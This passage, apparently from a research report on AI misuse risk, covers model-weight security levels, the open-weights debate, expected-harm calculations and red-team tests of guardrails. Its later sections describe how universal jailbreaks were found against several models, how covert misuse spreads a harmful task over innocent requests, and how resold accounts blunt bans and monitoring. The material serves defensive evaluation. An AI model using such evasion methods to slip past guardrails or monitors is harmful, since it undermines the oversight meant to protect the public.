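The 2024 study that defines the five attacker levels also defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, for companies that want to keep their weights secret. A company at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop individual professional hackers, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of detailed requirements from May 2026, describes SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

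A company needs more than good network security to reach the higher levels, because one that is at SL4 against remote hacking may still lose its weights to a badly paid contractor. *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the study its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists some of them, including bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover.

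Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their weights. But if the weights were stolen, much of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, so a company may spend less on security than the public would want.

Outsiders have little information for estimating a particular company's security level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, offers a personal estimate after saying that the information "is of course not publicly stated anywhere". A company might reasonably keep its weak points secret, but it could name the class of attacker it expects to stop without explaining how. Until companies do so, an outside modeller should calculate the risk at more than one level, such as SL2 and SL4, to see whether the missing information could change the conclusion.

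Several companies may hold models with similar abilities, and a thief needs to steal only one. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is about 23%. One company can lower that figure only slightly by improving its own security.

Theft also differs from open release in who ends up with the model. An intelligence service may keep stolen weights to itself, in which case amateurs gain nothing. A criminal might sell copies. If a copy reaches a public file-sharing network, the effect is much the same as an open release, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

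The lag between open and closed models affects who has reason to steal a closed model. Someone content with the abilities of a closed model from six months ago can often download an equivalent. Theft makes most sense for an attacker who needs the newest abilities immediately or wants a model the company has not released. States are the most likely to have such a need and be able to carry out the theft, so a threat modeller should be cautious about relying on protection below SL4 for a company's most advanced models.

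### The case for open weights

AISI warns about the risks of open models but also lists many benefits. Organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and pay only for computing. The provider cannot change it or take it away. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires access to weights.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, adds examples of open-source AI. A New Zealand broadcaster has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can diagnose disease in a cassava leaf using a phone without a signal. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones.

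There is also a political argument for open models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest case for them is preventing a mass concentration of power. If only a few companies hold the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes both sides of the argument that followed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a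 ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Some of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable models. The cassava model, for example, fits on a phone and poses little threat. But the arguments about concentrated power and cyber defence apply to the strongest models, which are also the ones that worry AISI, so the dispute is hardest to settle there.

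### Marginal risk

Many defenders of open release make the marginal-risk argument, which says that a developer should judge a model by what it adds to the tools already available. If an attacker can already download a model that is nearly as good, keeping a new one secret prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are published.

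The argument works best for a model that only matches other open models. It is much weaker for GLM-5.3, which succeeded on tasks where its predecessor had scored zero and which CAISI ranked as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The choice of baseline can also decide the answer. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, but attackers who used o3 had to get past OpenAI's guardrails and risk a ban. An open model with the same ability would still give them something new, because they could use it unobserved and as often as they liked. A fair comparison therefore has to include how difficult and risky it is to misuse the existing model, as well as its test scores.

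Every release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. Ten successive releases, each 4 points better than the last, would raise open models' scores by 40 points, though each would look like a minor change from its predecessor. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk too. A developer could set a limit on dangerous ability and withhold the weights of any model that exceeded it, even if a competitor had just released something similar.

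Supporters of open release can reply that such a limit achieves little if competitors ignore it. With lags of a few months, one company's restraint may only delay the spread of an ability. The delay still has some value if defenders use the time, and this argument weakens as more developers adopt the same limit.

A company that underestimates what attackers can do with a hosted model can later add guardrails or withdraw it. It can do neither after an open release, so it should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening an API.

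Little public evidence so far supports predictions of serious harm from GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model, more than a month after its release, weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time to discover and investigate an intrusion, and if attackers ran the model privately, its developer would have no logs connecting it to the attack.

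## From access to expected harm

To work out how much damage to expect, a threat modeller needs a list of who can reach an AI model and what each of them could do with it. The modeller must also estimate how often people will attempt an attack, what fraction of attempts will succeed and how much each success will cost. Multiplying these three estimates gives the expected harm, which is the average loss per year. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs $10 billion has an expected harm of $100 million a year, even though no attack happens in most years.

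Some of this harm would occur even without AI. Modellers therefore estimate the harm with and without the AI system, and treat the difference as the system's uplift.

Recent methods for estimating expected harm differ mainly in how they handle access. Clymer and colleagues count the time that attackers lose to guardrails. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on the release condition. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers have full access and estimates what they would do with it.

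### Time lost to guardrails

Clymer and colleagues designed their "uplift model" for a developer that hosts an AI assistant and protects it with guardrails. It covers one route to large-scale harm at a time, and the attackers are novices. The longer a novice works on an attack, the more likely they are to succeed, so the calculation starts from time. It needs these inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
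- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to invest
- *p(t)*, the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*

The last input has three versions: *p_none* for a world without the assistant, *p_pre* for an assistant with no guardrails and *p_post* for the assistant with its guardrails. The annual risk in each case is

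*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers spend each amount of time. The guarded assistant's uplift is the annual risk with that assistant minus the annual risk without any assistant.

Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and *p_none*. They estimate *p_pre* with the help of tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities. Nobody has to guess *p_post*, because the developer can derive it from *p_pre* and the evasion cost:

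*p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)*

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests the attacker makes and *Q* is the number they would make per week if nothing stopped them, so *r/Q* is the number of weeks the work would take with an unguarded assistant. *E(r)* is the extra time they need to get those requests past the guardrails, which the developer estimates by paying testers to try. This time varies between attackers, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a distribution. Under the equation, attackers get the same help from the guarded assistant, but later. Suppose someone needs answers to 60 requests and makes 10 a week. With an unguarded assistant, the work would take six weeks. If evading the guardrails adds another six, their chance of success after twelve weeks is the same as it would have been after six without guardrails.

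The paper's equation 2, which gives the risk without an assistant, mistakenly has *p_pre* where the definitions call for *p_none*. A developer who used the formula as printed would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one and could never find a positive uplift.

### A worked example

Suppose that 50 novices a year attempt an attack that causes $100 million of damage when it succeeds. Of these, 60% spend 4 weeks on it, 30% spend 12 weeks and 10% spend 26 weeks. Evading the guardrails doubles the time needed, so after 4, 12 and 26 weeks attackers have got only as far as they would have in 2, 6 and 13 weeks with an unguarded assistant. Suppose also that *p_pre* is 0 at 2 weeks, 2% at 6 weeks and 5.5% at 13 weeks. All these numbers are invented.

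| Weeks invested | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success, unguarded | Success, guarded | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk, unguarded | Annual risk, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0 | 1% | 0 | $0 | $30m | $0 |
| 12 | 15 | 1% | 5% | 2% | $15m | $75m | $30m |
| 26 | 5 | 5% | 15% | 5.5% | $25m | $75m | $27.5m |
| All | 50 | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.15% | $40m | $180m | $57.5m |

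In the 12-week group, for example, 15 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, produce an expected 0.75 successes and $75 million of damage. The assistant's uplift is $140 million a year without guardrails ($180 million minus $40 million) and $17.5 million with them.

The 12-week group accounts for $15 million of the remaining uplift. The guardrails defeat the 4-week attackers completely, and the 26-week attackers would do almost as well without AI. A developer wanting to reduce the uplift further should therefore look for guardrails that hold up against an attacker prepared to work for about three months.

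The result also depends on how evasion time grows with the number of requests. Suppose the attacker can instead spend two weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then use the assistant freely. The 4-week attackers still lose half their time and fail, but the 26-week attackers lose only two weeks instead of thirteen. If *p_pre* rises linearly between the values given above, the uplift is about $88 million, five times as much as before. The time testers need to find their first jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the developer also knows how long that jailbreak keeps working.

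The equation gives an implausible result when guardrails are very strong. If they tripled the time needed, annual risk would be about $32 million, $8 million less than without the assistant, even though attackers who found the assistant so slow could stop using it. A modeller can correct this by using the higher of *p_none* and *p_post* for each group, which makes the uplift zero in this case.

### The assumptions behind the uplift model

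Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. The right-hand column below gives an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | A more capable assistant shortens the work to days |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | An easier attack, or news of a successful one, attracts more people |
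| Attempts are independent of each other | Attackers share methods and jailbreaks |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes each success more damaging |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant | They skip requests that the guardrails block and look elsewhere |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more | Software makes thousands of requests on their behalf |

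The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed may be the most important of these. If the unguarded assistant in the worked example also doubled the number of people who tried, annual risk would be $360 million and the uplift would be $320 million instead of $140 million. A developer could allow for this by using a high value of *a* in the world with the assistant, but it has little evidence for choosing that value.

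The method works best for attacks that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, as may be true of some cyberattacks. The developer has to argue separately that its assistant adds little risk by other routes or in the hands of experts.

The calculation can also include measures outside the developer's control. If better emergency planning halved the damage from each successful attack, the guarded assistant's uplift in the example would fall from $17.5 million to $8.75 million with no change to the guardrails.

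### How fast risk rises after a jailbreak

Guardrails that work at launch may fail later, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears. From then on, the assistant behaves as if it had no guardrails. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace.

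In the worked example, suppose the jailbreak appears when an attacker is eight weeks into a 12-week attempt. The attacker has so far made as much progress as they would have made in four weeks with an unguarded assistant. They work at the full unguarded rate for the last four weeks, so they finish with the equivalent of eight unguarded weeks. Their chance of success is about 3%, compared with 2% if the guardrails had held and 5% with no guardrails at all.

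The researchers ran the simulation many times with their example settings, and annual risk exceeded the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer commits to repairing the guardrails or restricting access within one month, so it would act in time.

The one-month limit is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say, and the three months would change with the settings. They assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when, which seems optimistic if anyone can find it online. They warn that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation is most useful to a developer that enters its own estimates and finds it has less time than it planned for.

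### Release conditions as a multiplier

The uplift model needs detailed measurements of one developer's guardrails. Anterola and colleagues want to compare developers and release conditions, so they use a simpler calculation. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They add up the extra harm that AI causes across all types and multiply the total by an "exposure scalar", which is 1 for a public API and higher or lower for other release conditions.

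They apply this to cyberattacks by people with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They start from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker, from AT1 (low-skilled and numerous) to AT5 (state-level). The tiers adapt RAND's levels to AI-assisted attacks.

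For ransomware attacks on large businesses, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at $4 million each. That comes to $100 billion. They assume that the AI model leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra ones succeed, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year with a public API. The table shows their scalars for each tier and the resulting totals.

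| Release condition | AT1 | AT2 | AT3 | AT4 | AT5 | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | $135.8bn |
| Public API | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $67.9bn |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3bn |
| Trusted access through an API | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

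A scalar combines how many attackers in the tier get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it and how often they escape detection. Anterola and colleagues multiply these and add an allowance for leakage. Trusted access has the widest range of scalars because they expect few low-skilled attackers to pass an identity check, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

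Nobody has measured these scalars. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and say their evidence is weakest on how well release conditions work. To replace the guesses, auditors would need to measure how often identity checks accept impostors, how often jailbreaks succeed, how many accounts attackers take over and how well the developer protects the weights.

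The scalars for trusted access look low given the resellers that Anthropic found in 2026. If resale and stolen keys raised the scalar for AT1 and AT2 to 0.02, the added harm under trusted access would be about $1.2 billion a year instead of $0.32 billion. That would exceed the $1 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues take from American state laws as a reference. To stay below that level, a release condition has to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Anterola and colleagues present the 1.5% figure as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing programme meets it.

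The $67.9 billion estimate depends little on what the AI model can do. By the same method, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year through a public API, because most of the total comes from assumed increases in phishing, fraud and other common attacks by AT1 and AT2. The calculation is therefore better for comparing release conditions than for comparing the danger of different models.

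Two omissions also affect the total, in opposite directions. The calculation covers only extra attempts, so it excludes the harm AI adds by improving attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10% to the 12% assumed for new ones, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out the benefits of AI to defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from AT1 and AT2, the total would be $30.7 billion.

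They make a strong claim only about the public API, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of estimates for global cybercrime. Even if they had overestimated every increase in attempts by a factor of ten, the added harm would still be $6.8 billion. But these figures exclude any benefit to defenders, so they don't show that a public release would leave the world worse off.

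### Nine models of cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues took much of their approach from two December 2025 papers led by the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method. The second paper applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and classifies the attackers using RAND's five levels.

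The method has six steps. The modeller chooses representative scenarios and breaks each one into quantities that experts can estimate. The modeller then estimates the risk without AI, chooses a measure of AI ability, asks experts how that ability would change each quantity, and combines the answers.

Murray and colleagues describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into stages drawn from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, all of which the attacker must complete. In their scenario of ransomware against a small or medium-sized business, a criminal group without AI has a 60% chance of getting into the network, then a 50% chance of running its software there, 70% of gaining higher privileges and 65% of reaching other machines. The chance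 of completing all four stages is about 14%, and the later stages reduce the overall chance of success to 6.4%. Ten such groups making 200 attempts each, at about $0.8 million of damage per success, cause roughly $102 million of harm a year.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked, for example, how likely a group would be to get into a network if its AI could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the small-business scenario. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed the answers and revised their own.

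This took so much of the experts' time that the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. They gave it five "personas", such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step, Monte Carlo simulation, carries the uncertainty in the estimates through to the result. The researchers turn each estimate into a range of possible values with a probability for each. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplies them to get an annual loss. After many thousands of repetitions, the losses form a distribution that shows how likely different sizes of loss are.

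The AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected harm from amateur phishing rose most, partly because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about the targets. An AI that could solve all the test tasks raised the chance of a successful attack further in every scenario except espionage. The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase.

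Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools of the time would hinder a skilled attacker. The drop is also partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI would make such attacks less harmful.

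Human experts and a language model both made estimates for the small-business scenario. The language model's probabilities differed from the experts' by 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. If the same is true of the other scenarios, their results are much too low, but there are no human estimates to check them against.

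Even the language model's own estimates for this scenario vary widely. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely annual loss was about $103 million, but 90% of the simulated losses lay between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With an AI that could solve every task, the most likely loss was $196 million, and 90% of the losses lay between $30 million and $2.9 billion. Because the two ranges overlap so much, the estimates are much stronger evidence that losses would rise than of how much they would rise.

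The upper setting has also become less hypothetical. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because leading models solved about 93% of its tasks and it could no longer distinguish between them.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they have got past the guardrails or because they have altered an open model. They suggest that future versions could multiply the result by the probability of getting such access. They left this factor out because guardrails were still so easy to defeat that a determined attacker could usually succeed. The assumption is reasonable for an open model, but for a hosted one it gives roughly the unguarded case in the uplift model. A modeller still has to account for the difficulty of evading the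 guardrails.

### Expected harm as a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose that AI companies define dangerous levels of misuse in terms of expected harm. Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, so the same model could cross one and not the other. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated network attack in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview completed it in six, and Anthropic restricted the model even though its policy had no threshold for cybersecurity and did not require the restriction.

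A threshold based on expected harm would also take access into account. A developer might use a model internally without exceeding the threshold, and then exceed it by offering the same model through a public API. A threshold based only on the model's abilities would treat the two cases alike.

A threshold is useful only if an outsider can check whether a company has crossed it, and nobody can observe expected harm directly. The lowest cybersecurity trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose is therefore based on a test result. It is met if a model completes the simulated network attack at all within a fixed computing budget, and they say it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. To keep one lucky run from deciding the outcome, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This safeguard fails with the type of interval they chose, because a single success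 always puts the lower end above zero.

In biology, Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the harm or set a threshold, but they could say which measurements were missing. Modern attempts at sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record from which to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people an attack would harm. The AI's contribution is also harder to judge, because a model that makes planning much easier may have little effect on the final risk if the physical work remains the main obstacle.

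Expected harm is an average, so it can also hide the outcomes that matter most. A guaranteed loss of $100 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected harm, but a government might accept the first and forbid the second. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed some amount. Their simulation can calculate that probability, but they warn that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate, so the result would be least reliable for the worst cases.

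### What guesses are good for

One objection to all these methods is that multiplying several guesses produces another guess, and stating it in dollars makes it look like a measurement. A company that chooses its own inputs can also choose ones that give a convenient answer. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a threshold of $20 million a year. No expert can reliably tell whether there will be 50 attempts a year or 60, but the guarded assistant passes at 50 ($17.5 million) and fails at 60 ($21 million).

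Clymer and colleagues reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution when the conclusion is sensitive to the details, as it is here. A developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic inputs, though they add that this may cause false alarms and burden the developer unnecessarily.

Their reply is stronger for some uses than for others. In the worked example, doubling the number of attempts or the damage doubles every dollar figure, but the guardrails still remove 87.5% of the uplift. A developer can therefore usefully compare two guardrails even if its estimates of attempts and damage are badly wrong, but it cannot use the same estimates to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

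Murray and colleagues defend publishing the numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both say that AI "significantly" helps ransomware groups may have very different increases in mind. In the small-business scenario, the human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though Murray and colleagues note that a probability cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the answers can be. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using the estimates to set priorities and judge the direction of change.

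Another argument for the general method is that it can show which uncertainties are largest and so which measurements would help most. The nine cyber models give this argument limited support, because all four quantities contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total. Better data on any one of them would leave most of that uncertainty.

Both SaferAI papers point to nuclear power and aviation, which developed numerical methods over decades. US aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The nuclear industry also uses expert judgement where it lacks data, which lends some support to using it for AI risk. But estimates of AI risk may not become as accurate. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, whereas attackers respond to a strengthened defence by looking for a weak point elsewhere. Murray and colleagues expect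 to revise or replace their models constantly as criminals and defenders adapt.

Numerical estimates have the advantage that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when losses barely change, which should prompt a review. The estimates by Anterola and colleagues can be checked in the same way. They imply that releasing the weights of a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $136 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, an increase of more than a quarter. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. If attackers use it widely and losses rise by much less than a quarter, either the assumed growth in attacks was too high or defenders' own use of AI prevented much of the damage. To tell which, researchers would need to count attempted attacks as well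 as successful ones, but victims rarely report failed attempts.

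## Testing whether the assumed access is right

A threat model contains testable claims. If a developer assumes that a novice with an ordinary account would need three months to get past the guardrails, it can pay testers to try, then see how long they take. The result is useful only if the testers resemble the attacker, so much of the work is deciding whom they represent and what they need.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps:

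1. The developer states what the guardrails must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. It lists its guardrails. Some stop a person with access from getting harmful help, some keep attackers out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. It collects evidence from red teams (people paid to break the guardrails), fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather or assess part of this evidence.
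4. It plans regular retests, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the original claim, and ideally lets outsiders criticise its reasoning.

The later steps can reveal an error only if the first produces a specific claim. "Our agent resists misuse" is too vague to disprove. The hypothetical coding company could instead claim that a subscriber with an ordinary account, $1,000 and a month cannot get its agent to build a working exploit. A red team could prove that wrong. The principles don't cover theft of the weights, which needs separate tests of the company's security.

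### What a red team needs

A red team needs at least the access, time and information of the attacker it represents. If the coding company's testers use only the chat app and fail to break the model, the company learns nothing about what customers who can fine-tune it could do. Testers who work for two days cannot represent the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Attackers also share jailbreaks, so testers should start with the ones already in circulation.

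If testers have less access than the attacker and fail, the developer can't tell whether the guardrails were strong or the testers had too little access. Giving testers more access than the attacker is the safer error, partly because a dozen testers may have to represent thousands of attackers. If a well-equipped team succeeds, the developer still has to ask whether a novice could have done the same. Novices often don't need to find a jailbreak themselves, because one skilled person can find one and publish it.

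Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately from the other guardrails. They count each ban as a time penalty because their uplift formula measures guardrails by how much time attackers lose. A developer that banned testers at their first flagged request would learn how fast its monitoring works, but little about how long the other guardrails would hold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the safety case, adds that testing every guardrail at once is often impractical.

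Suppose a red-team tester needs 40 hours to get all the answers, and the developer would have banned them five times along the way. If a second team finds that each new account takes two days to get, the bans add ten days to the time an attacker needs. If it finds that a reseller replaces accounts within an hour, the bans add at most five hours, so they protect the system much less even though the red team's result is the same.

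### Red-team results in 2026

In January, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the test conditions. Testers had free API access to a model behind the new classifiers, were given sample questions with marking criteria, and could earn up to $35,000. They had to find one method that got the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

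No tester got the model to answer all eight questions. One tester took 30 hours to find a method that got answers to more than five, which the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability. The paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and by that definition the testers did find one. Testers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new version would have produced about 1.7, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement.

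In April, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic use. OpenAI then changed the guardrails, but AISI couldn't verify the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external tests. That shows the launch version could stop attacks OpenAI already knew about, but it doesn't show whether experts could have developed a new jailbreak with another six hours of work.

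Claude Fable 5 followed in June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Other researchers reported the disputed jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. In the same card, Anthropic describes breaking its cyber guardrails as "extremely difficult", though not impossible. Both descriptions could be fair if very few people have AISI's skills. A threat model that relies on this should make that assumption explicit and consider what happens if one of those people shares the method.

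Later tests went better for the developers. In September, Anthropic reported that the contractor Trajectory Labs had tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests, and had found no universal jailbreak and built no complete exploit with the model alone. An automated attacker from Gray Swan got useful information on only two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks.

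January's total of 1,736 hours covers everyone's work, including all the failures, while AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5 is the time one successful attack took to develop. The first figure is nearly 300 times the second, but this doesn't mean that January's guardrails were nearly 300 times as strong. A closer comparison is between the six hours and the 30 hours behind January's best attack, though these figures concern different subjects and the January attack did not succeed on every question.

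The testers differed too, and this may matter more than the hours. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no method that worked on all eight questions against the version before January's. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to CNAS, it needs only the model's responses, so black-box access is enough. A developer that relies on bounty hunters to test its guardrails should therefore not assume that the result holds for a well-funded team.

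Better reporting would make some comparisons possible. CNAS proposes grading each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is and how many people could obtain it. Anthropic uses a similar scale that also counts the human effort needed to turn a jailbreak into an attack. With either scale, readers still need a description of the testers' access to judge which attackers the result applies to.

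### Harm spread over innocent requests

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1. In ten of them, according to Anthropic, the testers had divided the task into requests that the company's policy allows, without showing the model the overall aim. Six of the ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a less capable model. Anthropic expects such models would do about as well on their own. A control group using only the weaker model could test that.

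Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a benchmark for this kind of attack. They needed questions that a weak, unguarded model could not answer and a strong, guarded model would refuse. Otherwise an attacker would not need the strong model, or would not need to hide anything from it. They had a language model write 4,800 candidate questions, then kept those where three strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused to help and weak models usually failed. This left fifty multiple-choice biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

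The table shows the percentage of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly with the help of each strong model.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Task spread over several requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

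Covert misuse made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted direct requests and jailbreaks best. A developer that had tested GPT-5 only with direct requests and jailbreaks would have thought it much safer than it was. The scores overstate the help attackers got, because guessing among four options gives about 25%. The questions also have no expert-checked answers, and fifty questions are too few to show small differences reliably. All the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

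Brown and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could spot the attacks. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the covert requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless requests also concerned hazardous biology, which made them harder to tell from the harmful ones than most real traffic would be.

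A larger classifier's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was given up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in a user's history together, although attackers who adapted to this defence could still cause many false alarms. The improvement makes sense because even an excellent classifier can detect little in a request that is innocent by itself.

The defence assumes that the provider can link all of an attacker's requests to one person. The provider may be unable to do this if the attacker buys access from a reseller with 20,000 accounts. A threat model should not assume that a developer can monitor all of a user's activity without a test of how easily one attacker can appear to be several users.

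### Results with and without guardrails

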